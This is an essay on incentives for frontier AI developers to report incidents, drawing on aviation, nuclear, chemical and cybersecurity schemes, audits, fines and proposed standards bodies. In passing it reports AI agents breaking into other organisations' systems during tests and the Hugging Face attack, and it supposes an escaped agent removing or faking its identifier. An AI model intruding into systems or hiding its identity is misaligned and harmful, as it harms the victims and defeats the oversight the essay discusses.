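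The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 shields cyber threat sharing from antitrust claims and protects companies from some other lawsuits. It expired on 30 September 2025. Congress has since revived it for short periods, with gaps between them, and a stopgap funding bill in September 2026 moved the expiry date to 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Stopgap funding bill temporarily extends key cyber info-sharing law*). Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the responsible committee, has blocked a long renewal unless Congress also restricts government pressure on social media companies. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked for a ten-year renewal in the annual defence bill (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). Only the House version of the bill contained one.

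The lapse gives a rough idea of how much the legal protection mattered. Michael Daniel, who leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, had not seen "too much change" in sharing, according to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), but he thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organisations from starting to share or from sharing more. Security companies that already exchange data every day may be less sensitive to legal risk than a hospital or a water utility, so his experience could understate the effect elsewhere. It suggests that organisations used to sharing can continue through a period of legal doubt, and that the protection matters more to newcomers.

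### What went with lasting contributions

Companies and pilots that contributed little faced different consequences in each institution, and these differences seem to have mattered more than how easily others could see that they were contributing little.

| Institution | Who could see that somebody gave little | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| NASA's reporting system | Usually nobody | No protection if the FAA discovered the violation |
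| INPO | Inspectors, then other chief executives | A poor rating, higher premiums, pressure from the board or the NRC |
| Responsible Care | Nobody outside the firm at first, auditors from 2005 | Offers of help, and no expulsions in the first decade |
| Automated Indicator Sharing | CISA | Nothing |

CISA kept sending the feed to participants that it could see had contributed nothing. NASA can't tell which pilots have stayed silent, but it doesn't need to, because they lose something of value by not reporting. The two institutions with the strongest records rewarded contributing or penalized not contributing, whereas chemical companies and cybersecurity participants got most of what they wanted just by joining.

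Both of those institutions also kept the custodian separate from a regulator with enforcement powers. Pilots confide in NASA, and its receipt is valuable to them because the FAA can suspend them. Nuclear operators let in INPO's inspectors, and the NRC can close a plant that ignores INPO. *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, Tuck School of Business' summary of King's research, also lists outside pressure and impartial evaluation among the features of effective programmes.

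Four cases can't establish that these features caused the contributions to last. People study NASA's system and INPO because they survived, and a reporting scheme that closed after three years leaves few records for comparison. The two successes also share conditions other than their rules. Their contributors did not compete much over the information they gave, the equipment changed slowly enough for old lessons to stay useful, and accidents were too conspicuous to hide. Any of these conditions could explain their success as well as the rules do, and none applies to AI developers to the same degree.

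The outcomes aren't comparable either, because NASA counts reports, INPO rates plants, and King and Lenox measured emissions. Only the chemical studies compared members with similar non-members, and they showed that members' emissions could fall even when the programme was ineffective. INPO can't be tested this way because every operator joined. Responsible Care would have looked like a success if researchers had judged it only by its members' own progress, which is how most people judge INPO.

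Changes to one rule within a single industry are more informative than comparisons between industries. When the FAA handed its incident-reporting programme to NASA, the custodian changed but the pilots and their mistakes did not, so the programme's later growth is fairly good evidence for keeping reports away from the enforcer. But the FAA had run the programme for less than a year, and pilots might have come to trust it more with time. Outside certification in the chemical industry and the lapse of the 2015 cybersecurity law tested two other popular remedies, audits and legal protection. Neither change appears to have had much effect on what established members did.

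## Rules that raise contributions, and who enforces them

Audits and legal protection changed little for established members of the chemical and cybersecurity schemes. They could do more for AI developers, depending on why a developer does not report. A rule can make reporting less damaging to a firm, make a failure to report easier to discover, or increase what the firm loses if it is caught.

In the six-firm example, a firm lost future reports worth 18 units if the others discovered its silence. Suppose a firm would lose 12 units by reporting a serious break-in, and the others have an even chance of discovering its silence. It expects to lose only 9 by staying silent, so it doesn't report. The table shows the smallest change in each term that would make the firm report if nothing else changed. The last column shows these changes for a training error that the others would discover only 5%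 of the time.

| Tool | Term it changes | Break-in (50% chance of discovery) | Training error (5% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe harbour or trusted custodian | Cost of reporting, now 12 | Cut to 9 | Cut to 0.9 |
| Audits and outside detection | Chance of discovery | Raise to 67% | Raise to 67% |
| Fine for hiding an incident | Loss on discovery, now 18 | Add a fine of 6 | Add a fine of 222 |
| Benefits only for contributors | Value of membership, now 18 | Raise to 24 | Raise to 240 |

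Modest changes are enough to get the break-in reported. For the training error, a fine or better benefits would have to be enormous, so inspection is hard to avoid. Combining inspection with other tools makes it easier. If a safe harbour halved the cost of reporting to 6, auditors would need to find only a third of hidden errors.

### Protecting a firm that reports

A safe harbour can cover other lawsuits as well as antitrust claims. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes one that would protect developers from liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. A court could refuse to admit the report as evidence but still let victims prove their case from other records. OpenAI could then report, with less legal risk, that a monitoring system it already had would have caught the Hugging Face attack a day earlier.

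If the protection also covered the incident itself, a careless developer could report every break-in and never compensate anyone. A developer could also wait to file a report until a journalist called. The FAA's protection for pilots avoids both problems by excluding deliberate violations and setting a ten-day limit. An AI version would need a similar limit, preferably counted from the first warning staff saw rather than from when they discovered the incident.

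A trusted custodian reduces the damage by controlling who sees the report. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2025) reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries, including aviation, dams, pesticides and healthcare. They found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold firms responsible. A firm will not volunteer its mistakes to an agency that may fine it for them. They suggested that policymakers who want both learning and accountability may need separate systems.

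Confidentiality has drawbacks too. If the custodian withholds names, members can't tell who is contributing. The custodian also becomes a target. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* warns that a body with early access to every leading developer's models would be among the world's most valuable targets for spies. One leak could make all the members more reluctant to report.

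### Finding what a firm did not report

IAPS suggests that auditors approved by regulators could help detect misreporting. An auditor with access to a developer's logs could search them the way Anthropic searched its own test runs. The developer would then have to consider that an auditor might find an incident that left no trace outside the company.

An audit depends on the auditor being willing to look for problems. A company that chooses and pays its auditor can replace one that finds too much. An auditor may also have helped cause the problem it is auditing. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), written by staff of Irregular and RAND, among others, recommends better protocols for auditing AI companies. It discloses that Irregular sells such services and could profit from the recommendation. Irregular was also involved in the tests during which several developers'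 models broke into other companies' systems, so it could hardly be a neutral auditor of those incidents.

Audits also give a firm a reason to keep fewer records. A law could require developers to preserve certain logs for a fixed period, so that a missing log would itself be a violation.

Outsiders can find incidents without the firm's help. Wei and Heim recommend collecting reports from everyone likely to know about an incident. They cite a study which estimated that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. Most reports came through one central system, but at least ten others contributed. Air traffic staff supplied 7% of all reports and added information to another 7%. An equivalent channel for AI would take reports from users, outside evaluators, the developer's own employees and companies whose systems an agent enters. The developer's own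 reports would probably be much less complete than those on bird strikes, because AI incidents could embarrass the developer. An open channel also attracts mistaken and malicious reports, which somebody has to check.

### Making silence more expensive

A legal duty to report gives an authority grounds to penalise firms that don't. It may also make reporting less embarrassing, because customers have less reason to single out a firm when its rivals must report too. But a duty also encourages lawyers to look for the least a firm must disclose, and a narrow definition of what must be reported lets the firm disclose little.

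The penalty should apply to hiding an incident. Suppose an authority fines the firm 10 for hiding the break-in described in the table. The firm then expects to lose 14 by staying silent and 12 by reporting, so it reports. If the authority instead fines the firm 10 for the break-in itself whenever it learns of one, the firm expects to lose 22 by reporting and still 14 by staying silent, so the fine discourages reporting. Authorities will still want to punish recklessness, but they could substantially reduce the penalty for firms that report promptly.

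Fines must also be large enough to matter. California's SB 53 caps them at $1 million, equal to about 13 minutes of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

An exchange can discourage silence without fines by sending its warnings only to members that contribute. If it requires a quota of reports, members may send trivial ones to meet it, and an honest firm with few incidents that quarter would be penalised. One remedy is to accept a signed statement that the firm has searched its records and found nothing. A firm that hid an incident would then have to lie in writing, which regulators could punish more severely than silence. Such statements would also make it more informative when a firm reports no incidents, though a dishonest firm would still sign if it didn't expect an audit.

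Expulsion is the most severe penalty an exchange can impose by itself, but it works only if the firm needs the exchange. As in the six-firm example, members may do better to suspend the firm's access to routine material but keep sending it urgent warnings.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

Zaheed Kara's September 2026 brief for GovAI starts from the Hugging Face breach and makes seven recommendations to policymakers. Kara points out that EU rules do not require an independent outside investigation of an incident or make developers routinely share the lessons with the industry.

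| Recommendation | Main effect on a developer |
|---|---|
| Extend mandatory reporting to near misses | Removes "no harm done" as a reason for silence |
| Cover incidents in training, testing and internal use | Brings in models that the public never uses |
| Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases | Makes a partial account harder to sustain |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents | Helps victims find out whose model attacked them |
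| Specify what data developers must preserve | Gives investigators something to find |
| Pilot safe harbours for early, candid reports | Lowers the cost of reporting |
| Require plans to fix failures, check that firms carry them out and share the lessons | Gives other developers more benefit from each report |

Better attribution could have helped in July, when Hugging Face did not know whose model had attacked it. If the agent had carried a reliable identifier, Hugging Face could have contacted OpenAI days earlier, and OpenAI could not have kept its role secret. But an agent that escapes its developer's control might remove or fake its identifier, so attribution would probably work better for careless agents than for deceptive ones.

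The recommendations could work against each other if legislators adopted only some of them. Independent investigations make reporting an incident more burdensome, because a firm that files a report opens its internal messages to outsiders. Kara's safe harbours would offset some of this burden. If a legislature required investigations but dropped the safe harbours, developers could become more reluctant to recognise an incident as reportable.

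Kara also disagrees with the Frontier Model Forum about the broader duty, since the Forum wants to leave near misses largely to voluntary sharing. Kara has the better case for an event like Google's three break-ins, because "an agent entered another organisation's system without permission" is a clear enough test for a law, and the victim may be able to confirm what happened. The Forum is more persuasive about ambiguous behaviour inside a developer's systems. Models constantly do odd things in training, and a duty to report all of them would produce more reports than the custodian could handle.

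### Whether a duty crowds out candour

Legal duties could reduce voluntary reporting. In a study published in 2000, Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini followed ten day-care centres in Haifa, six of which began to fine parents who collected their children late. Lateness at those centres roughly doubled, and it stayed high after they dropped the fine. Parents seem to have treated the fine as the price of being late. A developer that now publishes an embarrassing finding because its researchers think it right might come to believe that a short legal filing is all it has to provide.

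But the parents paid a small, known price for something they wanted. Developers who fail to report under a reporting law can't count on a fixed penalty, especially if it rises with repeated violations. Companies also answer to lawyers and investors, so they may rely less on a sense of obligation than parents do.

A duty to report can also support voluntary reports, much as the FAA's power to punish pilots gives them a reason to report confidentially to NASA. Conditional cooperators are more willing to contribute when they know that rivals must contribute at least a minimum. OpenAI partly excused its silence about the German wiki by saying that the industry had no disclosure standard, and an agreed minimum would have weakened that excuse.

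The events of 2026 are weak evidence for either view. OpenAI published its technical report on the Hugging Face breach after California had said the breach fell below the state's threshold, so the lack of a state duty evidently didn't stop it. But OpenAI had also notified the EU and faced investigations elsewhere. A better test will come after the New York and Illinois laws take effect in January 2027. If legal duties make developers less candid, we would expect them to publish fewer accounts of incidents that fall outside the legal definition.

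Combining mandatory and voluntary reports could reduce the risk. The *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which experts convened by Governor Gavin Newsom published in June 2025, recommended mandatory reports from developers and voluntary reports from users. Users often see harm that the developer does not, and the authority can compare their reports with the developer's. The same mix would suit developers, who would have to report events that an outsider could verify and could voluntarily report the rest under legal protection. A separate body would need to hold the voluntary reports, or firms would worry that reporting a near miss might lead to a penalty.

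Congress may also set a national duty. According to the LessWrong post *Congress moves at tech pace*, Representatives Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026 with four cosponsors from both parties, and the bill's full name mentions independent evaluation and reporting.

### The planned standards authority

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a body they tentatively call the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself* reports that they had been discussing a standards body before Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for coordinated testing and auditing. According to 李, the authority would support outside testing of models before release, write rules for reporting incidents, define how developers should carry out their earlier voluntary promises, and certify auditors.

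The founders based the plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises. FINRA can fine, suspend or expel its members. Expulsion is a serious threat because American law generally requires firms that trade securities for the public to belong to it. Under the current plan, an AI developer that left the new authority could keep selling its models.

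That difference would matter more than the authority's rules. Suppose an expelled developer lost only goodwill worth 2, and the authority had an even chance of discovering a hidden incident. The developer would report an incident only if reporting it cost 1 or less. If expulsion meant losing American sales worth 500, the developer would report even when doing so cost up to 25 and the chance of discovery was only 5%.

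In the July proposal that inspired the authority, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested that developers submit models for testing up to 30 days before release, at first voluntarily. Once the process had been shown to work, testing would become a condition of deploying a model in the United States. But only a government could impose that condition, and the companies now plan to start without government oversight. Stan reported in September that they had wanted federal involvement until a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. According to 李, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed the idea, and the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves first.

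Testing before release also misses some of the most important incidents. The models that attacked Hugging Face were research models that OpenAI did not intend to release, so a test required only before release would not have covered them. Rules for incidents during training would have to cover such cases, and those rules depend on reports or inspections.

In late September the authority's enforcement powers and membership rules were still undecided. The planners did not expect the first round of evaluations to cover Meta or many developers of open models, though the standards could apply to those developers later if their models became capable enough. The candidates for scientific adviser included Beth Barnes, the head of METR, although the planners had not yet approached everyone on their lists. She has relevant experience, but METR reviews the same developers and might seek the authority's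 certification as an auditor, so her two roles might conflict.

### The White House Accord and its deadlines

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Amazon and Microsoft, both members of the Frontier Model Forum, did not sign. The signatories agreed to monitor their models during training and deployment, have an internal team check those controls, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work. Mascellino reported that they also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices.

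The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the White House's AI task force on 3 December. The task force had adopted its charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House’s AI task force gets to work*). The dates below are from Stan (2026), *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| Deadline | What each company agreed to do |
|---|---|
| End of 2026 | Set up its own team to check that its models are safe |
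| End of 2026 | Engage an outside auditor |
| End of 2026 | Publish a plan and timetable for technical controls |
| End of January 2027 | Apply minimum standards of its own to those controls |
| End of January 2027 | Try to convene independent directors to check whether it is keeping to the accord |

A company can do everything in this table once, and no date applies to later contributions. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The wording on the board meeting is also weak, since the White House said only that companies "will aim to" hold it by the end of January, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

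The accord could still improve each company's own safety, and an auditor who finds a hidden incident at least reports it to a committee of the company's board. Competitors may learn nothing from that report, but members could share their audit findings at the regular meetings on standards. If each auditor also published a yearly statement that included the number of incidents it found and the number the company had already reported, outsiders would have a first measure of how much each company holds back.

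In August, leading developers agreed to a voluntary framework that lets the US government review their most capable models. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Keeping it private may protect sensitive test methods, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether companies have kept their commitments.

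### Plans to collect reports more widely

The Trump administration's *AI Action Plan* of July 2025 called for an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center led by the Department of Homeland Security. The center would share information on AI security threats among operators of critical infrastructure, such as banks and power companies. Gekker and colleagues consulted more than 20 experts, who ranked trusted systems for sharing information and incidents second in importance among possible AI security projects and sixth in cost-effectiveness.

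The centre's focus on security threats would help with attacks on AI systems and attackers who use them, but might help less when a developer's own model misbehaves. Wei and Heim read the plan's related recommendation on federal incident response as mostly about security. The same department also runs Automated Indicator Sharing, to which very few participants contributed. A new centre that distributes everything for free would risk the same result. It could instead send urgent warnings to everyone and reserve its more detailed analysis for organisations that contribute.

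Singapore's prime minister, Lawrence Wong, proposed an international incident-reporting pilot on 28 October 2026, at an online meeting that Norway and Finland hosted. Interested countries would agree on common incident categories and what information to share, then test ways to exchange it securely before considering a wider framework, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). His proposal includes near misses that existing laws may not cover.

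Wong noted that knowledge about the safety of leading models currently comes from their developers, although governments and businesses also see failures when they use the models. If these users reported the failures, a developer would find it harder to hide a recurring fault. However, users would see few of the failures that occur during training.

The pilot would also create a free-rider problem among governments. Every participant benefits from the warning in a detailed report, but the country that sends it may embarrass a company whose investment it wants. Starting with a small group should help, because each government could see what the others sent. The pilot could also publish how many reports each country contributed without revealing their contents.

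### The dispute over self-regulation

Supporters of self-regulation argue that the companies have the knowledge and the money. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026), Hassabis wrote that a testing body would need substantial funding, probably mostly from industry, to hire excellent researchers and run large-scale tests. Companies can also write technical standards without waiting for a divided Congress, and revise them as the models change.

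The White House supports self-regulation partly because it does not want rules to slow American companies down. President Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Huang argued that trust and innovation don't conflict, because companies earn trust by being safe.

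Critics object to companies writing the rules for their own industry. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American laboratories of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs guardrails, but wrote that "the dispute is over who writes them, who gets to participate". Developers of open models fear that the new authority could become a barrier to entry. Bill Gates has called self-regulation insufficient for AI. Amodei, who signed the accord, described it as only "a start".

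The two sides disagree more about power than about expertise. Even critics who distrust the large developers may want those companies' engineers to design tests, and Hassabis's plan would eventually make testing compulsory. The harder problem is that an authority run by founders has a reason to weaken a standard that would delay a founder's product, or to word it so that it hurts a smaller rival more.

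Nuclear operators had some success policing each other, but they were backed by a regulator that could close a plant. AI developers now operate under a president who has resisted new safety rules and an accord that mentions possible laws only vaguely. Unless Congress or the states credibly threaten to regulate, self-regulation is likely to work better for writing test methods and exchanging technical warnings than for punishing members.

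### Who pays

The custodian, the auditors and the investigations all need funding, and each firm would rather have others pay. Voluntary funding has been unreliable. CSET's *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting* found that existing incident databases depended on volunteers and inconsistent donations.

Industry money creates a conflict of interest. The Council on Foreign Relations article compares it to bond issuers paying credit-rating agencies to rate their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust during the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit the conflict by having more public governors than industry representatives on its board, but the article warns that even public governors' interests can shift over time.

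One proposal is to divide the work of shared safety institutions by funding source. Only neutral, non-industry funds would pay for deciding what "safe" and "tested" mean, while companies would pay for shared testing equipment and software. This would keep company money away from the decisions where it could do the most harm. However, a hostile administration or a budget dispute could leave the standard-setters short of government money.

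A compulsory levy would be more dependable than donations, and easy to enforce because everyone would know when a payment was due. A levy of 0.1% on compute and infrastructure spending would have raised nearly $10 million from Anthropic alone in the third quarter of 2026. The money should go to a fund that neither the developer nor its auditor controls, and the fund could assign auditors to companies. An auditor would no longer risk losing a client by reporting bad news, although it would still need a guaranteed right to see the company's records. According to the council's article, developers now grant outsiders access to their models at their own discretion, under confidentiality agreements and one release at a time.

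### Who would sanction a leading member

A leading developer is the member whose reports the others most need and whose departure would hurt an institution most. If the three founders of the standards authority shared its budget equally, expelling one would cost it a third of its income. The remaining members could also face an antitrust claim for excluding a competitor.

Public authorities are more independent, but their powers differ greatly. California's maximum penalty is too small to matter much to a large developer, whereas the European Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover, or $1.5 billion for a company with sales of $50 billion. The Commission's financial threat is the most credible, provided that the incident falls under EU law and the Commission learns of it. The White House can criticise a signatory that breaks the accord, but the accord creates no new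 legal requirements.

Small penalties are easier to impose on a powerful member than expulsion. Ostrom found that lasting systems for sharing water and pasture usually punished a first offence lightly and repeated offences more severely. An AI institution could begin by naming a member that missed a required statement, then raise its fees, and finally suspend its access to routine material. Each member could also deposit money, which it would forfeit if an independent panel found that it had hidden an incident. In the break-in example, a deposit of 6 would be just enough to make the firm report.

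In the worst cases, the institution could refer a member to a regulator. It would have to refer firms only for hiding incidents, and never pass on what they had reported in confidence, or members would stop reporting. The standards authority's founders could agree on such rules most easily before it opens, while none of them knows which will break them first. Once one of the three has hidden a serious incident, it will have a reason to oppose any penalty.
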